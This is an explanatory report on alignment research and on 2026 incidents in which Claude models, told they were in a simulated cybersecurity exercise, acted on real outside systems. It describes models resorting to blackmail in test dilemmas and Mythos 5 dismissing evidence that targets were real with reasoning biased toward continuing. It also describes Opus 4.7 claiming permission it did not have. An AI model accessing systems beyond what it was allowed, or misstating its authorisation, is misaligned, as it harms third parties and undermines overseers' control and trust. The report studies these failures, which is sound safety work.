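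In another set of experiments, researchers used no demonstrations and instead trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. None of this material was aimed at blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, models trained this way gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

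In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in long audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The study covered only faults that researchers already knew how to measure.

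Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of its models, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from inside the company rather than an experiment, but it is seven months more recent than the work of Kutasov and colleagues and covers more of what happens in practice. The two are compatible. The fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% of runs is real generalisation, because nothing in the training depicted the test, but the model still resorted to blackmail in about one run in five.

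Better scores would not settle the question either. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent runs, one can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of runs of that kind. That limit does not apply to kinds of situations the testers did not think of.

### When the simulation was real

Claude models accidentally encountered situations outside their training in four incidents. They were told during cybersecurity exercises that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to real systems. The models treated outsiders' systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents in September 2026.

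A model that has been told everything is simulated should need good evidence to conclude otherwise, but evidence adds up. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely in the real world. Each sign doubles the odds that the situation is real, so odds of 1 to 99 become about 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. If the model instead dismisses each sign because a good simulation might contain it, the probability stays at 1% however many signs there are.

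Claude Mythos 5 reasoned much like this in the most serious incident. After finding several genuine web addresses, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". The model was able to recognise signs of a real system, but rarely did so during the run. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, one at a time and without the history, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement for about 1%. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

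The model's judgement also got worse as the run went on. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers soon after committing to a plan, but in only around 15% well before the midpoint of the run. Reminders also became less effective as the model took further steps. It stopped 90% of the time when a message repeating the limits of the exercise was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when three of its own steps came after the message.

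A failure to recognise the situation does not fully explain the model's behaviour. At one point in the run, adding signs that the target was real made the model say it might be real in about 88% of cases, up from about 11%, but did not clearly change what the model did. It abandoned its course only when told unambiguously that the system was real, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In July, Anthropic took the models' written reasoning at face value and said that they appeared to believe the targets were simulated. It now thinks that claim was too strong, and that the reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let the model continue.

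Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, whereas a notice that access was forbidden cut the rate at which it continued from about 69% to 23%. A model could therefore recognise that a system was real and still be wrong about whether it was allowed to access it.

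Anthropic had not seen behaviour this severe in its earlier tests. None of its cybersecurity exercises had given a model both mixed signs about whether its surroundings were real and a task with no permitted solution. The company has since simulated the incidents. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Adding more kinds of alignment training also reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the lower rate of harmful actions may not carry over to real surroundings.
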